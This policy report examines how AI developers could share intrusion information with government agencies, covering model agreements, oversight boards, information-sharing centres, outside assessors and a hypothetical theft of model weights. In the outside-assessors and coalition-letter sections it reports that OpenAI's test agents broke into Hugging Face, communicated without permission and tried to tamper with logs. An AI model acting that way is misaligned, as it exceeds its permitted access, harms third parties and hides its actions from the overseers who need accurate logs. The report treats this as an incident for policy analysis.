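CISA (2025) has published a playbook that is close to a template, written for companies in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The playbook explains how to share information about incidents involving AI systems, which legal protections apply and what CISA does with the information. CISA urges companies to build it into their own response plans. Because the playbook is general, a developer would also need its own agreement specifying which of its servers hold conversations and who may open them. No such agreement between an agency and an AI developer seems to be public, so the terms below are illustrative.

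| Question | Possible term | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call? | Named people on each side, using phones that do not depend on the company's network | Very little |
| What goes at once? | Indicators and a timeline | The agency may lack context |
| Who may read conversations? | Company staff only, unless a judge issues a warrant for particular ones | Hours or days if a conversation is evidence |
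| Where do investigators work? | On company machines that record what they open | They cannot use secret search terms there |
| When does the agency delete data? | Personal material after 90 days unless a court case needs it | Later intelligence has less to match |
| What else may the agency do with it? | Nothing connected with regulation, export controls or purchasing | The agency may refuse to sign |

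The last term would be the hardest to obtain. An agency may lack the power to bind other departments, and no contract can override a warrant. Even a refusal would be useful, because the company would learn before an emergency which promises the agency would not make.

A private response firm can act as an intermediary when the company and the agency have no agreement or do not trust each other. The company pays for this and may wait longer for an answer. If the firm withholds the company's name, the agency cannot warn the company directly when it learns something new. Because the firm works for the company, the agency may want to check conclusions that favor the company.

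### Court approval and the victim's consent

These limits do not apply to information that an agency already holds, such as messages collected under Section 702. In 2023, the privacy board's majority proposed court approval for searches about Americans. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) notes that a federal district court has since found that these searches can violate the Fourth Amendment, which strengthens the constitutional case for the proposal.

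The consent exception that the board's chair suggested would work best if the company gave its consent in advance. A company that does not know it is a target cannot authorise a search that might reveal this, and an agency that asks permission has already partly warned the company. A developer could sign a standing consent covering its name, internet domains and server addresses. Employees in sensitive jobs could choose to add their own accounts. The agency could then search for those terms at once, but would need a judge's approval to search for anything else, such as a customer's name.

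The delay from seeking a judge's approval would mostly affect companies that had not signed a standing consent. The FBI now makes few enough victim queries for judges to handle those not covered by consent, although agents would still need a rule that lets them search first in a night-time emergency and seek approval within a few days. Nobody has tried this arrangement. Congress could include it when it decides whether to restore Section 702, but a standing consent should expire after a year or so because companies may otherwise forget what they agreed to.

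### Counting, notifying and inspecting

Published counts would show how often agencies take victims' data, which outsiders cannot now find out. The NCSC already publishes some figures about its work. It dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in twelve months, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. More useful figures would show how many companies handed over disk images, and how many of those companies' images included customers' private writing. Counting takes little work, but there are so few leading AI developers that a figure for them alone could identify a victim. Agencies could avoid this by grouping AI companies with the rest of the technology industry and publishing the figures a year late.

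Notifying users lets them protect themselves or object when an intruder or an agency has their conversations. The British bill would require data centres and managed service providers to promptly notify customers likely to suffer from a significant attack, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. That requirement does not cover what investigators later receive. A developer could promise its users both kinds of notice without waiting for a law.

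Inspectors can check whether an agency kept its promises if they have access to its files and cannot easily be fired for reporting what they find. Australia's law expressly lets ASD share protected reports with the official who inspects the country's intelligence agencies. American inspectors general have similar duties but less job security than the statute suggests. President Trump dismissed 18 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

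Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, at least in theory. But the repeated short extensions of the 2015 Act meant that companies had to keep asking whether the law still protected them. The think tank FDD (2026) wants a long renewal. A better design would put an expiry date on the agencies' permission to use the data for anything beyond cyber defence, and make the companies' legal protection permanent. Congress could then let that contested permission lapse without discouraging anyone from reporting.

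### The Cyber Safety Review Board and the coalition letters

The United States briefly had an independent body for reviewing major intrusions, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Biden administration created it by executive order, with members from government and industry, and it could only advise. It reviewed Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and the hacking group Lapsus$, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS guts board investigating Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon*.

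The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for American and British victims. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and blamed a cascade of security failures at Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the report raised and said the company was acting on every recommendation that applied to it. His statement did not show that the problems had been fixed, but few other bodies have obtained so much from such a large company by asking questions and publishing the answers.

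In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, and told them they could reapply. The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had breached American telephone companies. The hackers had reportedly obtained a nearly complete list of the telephone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring, so the unfinished review was directly relevant to how safely companies hold investigators' secrets. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that Senator Ron Wyden was among those who criticised the timing.

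A board is a poor check on a department that can dismiss it in a day. To survive a change of government, it would need to be established by statute and have members with fixed terms, although the privacy board had both and still lost its quorum. The Cyber Safety Review Board also concentrated on how intruders got in. To review what agencies do with a victim's data, a successor would need access to the agencies' files, and it should exclude serving officials from reviews of their own agencies. Reviews take months and do not speed up a response. They may also make companies more guarded if plaintiffs can use the findings in court.

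After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, campaigners had to ask politicians for an investigation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) was sent to President Trump on 30 July. Its 15 signatories, mostly from groups that work on AI policy or safety, asked the administration to investigate with help from independent auditors and to assess whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms had been adequate. The letter said OpenAI had "diligently reported" the incident.

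A day later a larger and more left-leaning coalition wrote to Congress. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* put more blame on OpenAI, which had designed the test, set the agent's objectives and controlled the safeguards. The signatories included dozens of groups, some of them environmental, and several academics. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* suggested that a Republican Congress might be reluctant to act on advice from such groups.

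Six weeks later, on 10 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and asked OpenAI for details, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cyber agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. The earlier letters may not have prompted either step, since a former Anthropic researcher had also alarmed Congress that week. Ten House members from both parties then wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported.

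Almost all this attention has gone to OpenAI's conduct rather than to what the FBI did with Hugging Face's report. The letter asking the White House to review reporting mechanisms was broad enough to cover the FBI's role. A standing board could have started a review without such a letter.

### An information-sharing centre for AI companies

Developers could also reduce their need for agencies by comparing the attacks they face. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where competitors exchange warnings. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's testing centre and the national cyber director to set up an ISAC for AI.

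Progress on the federal centre has been slow. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group". There is no sign that the centre has opened since. Parallel groups have already appeared, including a private organisation that launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025).

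In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, promptly notify anyone affected and accept independent governance that no single company could control. The reports of near misses may be the most valuable, because an agent's blocked attempt to access something forbidden never makes the news. Public Citizen's coalition objected that voluntary alliances cannot compel anyone to join or hold members to account.

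The government's main achievement has been in a related field, the sharing of information about software flaws. In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and operators of essential services would share flaws that AI had found, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The presidential order behind the group also produced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run. Gold Eagle checks reported flaws, removes duplicates and speeds up repairs. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the questions a company should consider before joining. Information about a flaw is easier to share than information about an intrusion because it usually includes no private data.

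Legal protection for candid discussion has also shrunk. Homeland Security's former council for talks with industry gave participants liability protection. Its 2026 replacement does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to say less in meetings.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres usually seat analysts from several organisations together, so this would probably mean more contact with agencies, and would suit developers that trust them. An industry centre suits developers that do not trust agencies. It could tell a developer that two rivals had seen the same intruder, but not which foreign ministry the intruder reported to.

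### Outside assessors

Independent assessors can check a company's account of an intrusion without giving the company's data to a government agency. OpenAI's use of METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented trial of this approach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had communicated without permission and tried to tamper with logs, findings that OpenAI had little reason to invent.

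OpenAI still restricted the assessors tightly, limiting them to 7–13 July, the period it considered relevant. Representative Greg Casar gave the period as 26 June to 13 July in a letter to the company. He complained that "hand-picked investigators" had received six days of supervised access and had not seen all the models' output. Whichever dates are right, OpenAI decided what the assessors could examine. They could not examine anything that happened earlier, or in the days when OpenAI had not yet realised what its agents had done.

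When a company controls what outsiders can see, it can protect conversations and trade secrets, but it can also hide mistakes. One remedy is to have someone else choose the assessors. A House bill introduced in July would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits by firms that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Commerce also restricted Anthropic's exports, so a developer might see those auditors as less independent than the bill's sponsors do.

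### An emergency line to strong models

Some victims need help from AI models more than help from a government agency. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs. In October 2026, during a 48-hour attack on OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, leading models helped its staff for a while and then refused. OpenCode had earlier applied to an OpenAI programme that loosens restrictions for defenders, and OpenAI happened to accept it during the attack. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee had already complained to OpenAI in a July letter that models' guardrails can block defenders (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

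Two Yale law students writing in Mint want the US government to set up an equivalent of 911 for victims of intrusions. Verified victims would get monitored access to strong models without the usual restrictions for perhaps 72 hours. CISA could verify many callers quickly because nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service. Callers who lied would be committing a crime, since it is illegal to lie to a federal agency.

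The proposal would let a company get government help while telling the government little more than its name and that it is under attack. The main danger is that an impostor could obtain an unrestricted hacking tool for three days. An American perjury or fraud charge would do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer, so monitoring would have to catch him within minutes. Monitoring would also create a privacy problem, because the model's provider would see any logs the victim uploaded, including data belonging to the victim's customers.

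The line would help smaller companies most. A leading developer has strong models of its own, can loosen their restrictions for its security staff, and would be reluctant to upload its secrets to a rival. Hugging Face's solution, running a downloaded model on its own machines, avoids both the impostor problem and the privacy problem, but it depends on a good enough model being free to download.

### A suspected state theft of model weights

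Suppose a developer finds an intruder on a Friday night copying files from servers that hold both model weights and users' conversations. The intruder's tools resemble those of a foreign intelligence service. Assume the developer has already signed an agreement with the FBI on the terms above, retained a response firm, and given standing consent to searches for its name. Congress, in this scenario, has also passed a use limitation like Australia's.

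The safeguards save time at first. A named employee telephones the FBI and sends indicators within minutes, because nobody has to negotiate. The use limitation gives the company's lawyers one less reason to delay the call. Agents can search existing intelligence for the company's name without a judge's approval. Meanwhile, the company disconnects the servers from outside networks. It needs no agency's help to do this, and the step may matter more than everything else it does that night.

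By Saturday the FBI says it recognises the attacker but cannot explain how, and it asks for complete images of the servers. The response firm could remove users' conversations from the images in a day or two, but this minimisation could hinder attribution. The intruder may have used a stolen customer account, and the removed conversations would contain the evidence. The company should send the system files immediately, keep the sealed copy, and let the FBI seek a warrant for the conversations in any account the intruder used. This would delay one line of inquiry by perhaps a day, but it would avoid handing over millions of other users' conversations.

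The FBI also wants secrecy, while users have an interest in knowing that someone has copied what they wrote. These interests conflict only in part, because users need to know what the thief took and when, and the notice can leave out who he was and how the government knows. But any notice would alert the thief that the company has found him, which is a good reason to wait while he is still inside the network. That reason mostly disappears once the company has evicted him, because he can see that he has lost his access.

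An agency might still ask the company to keep quiet about the theft so that it can watch the server that received the weights. A judge should decide, because the company can't assess the request without the intelligence behind it and the agency tends to prefer secrecy. A delay of two weeks, renewable only by the court, would be reasonable. But if the stolen conversations include those of dissidents from the attacker's country, the company should warn them privately at once, because their safety should come before the investigation.

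Notifying users also slightly weakens the use limitation. Under Australia's rule, information that a company lawfully makes public loses its protection, so a regulator could use the notice but not the company's report to ASD. Developers should accept this, because the notice contains only what their users were entitled to know.

The agreement would require the FBI to delete personal material 90 days after the theft, which makes later investigation harder because analysts might only then be finding signs that somebody was running the stolen model. They could still compare those signs with the indicators, which the FBI would keep. If they needed an employee's messages again, they would have to ask the company or a judge, and could get them only if the company had kept them.

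The use limitation creates the hardest conflict when the investigation shows that the developer had ignored basic precautions for months. A regulator could not build a case on the company's own report, even though the theft may harm other people. But weakening the protection afterward would teach other developers not to report intrusions. It is better to keep the promise and let regulators use their own powers to demand the security records, which predate the intrusion and which the developer never volunteered.
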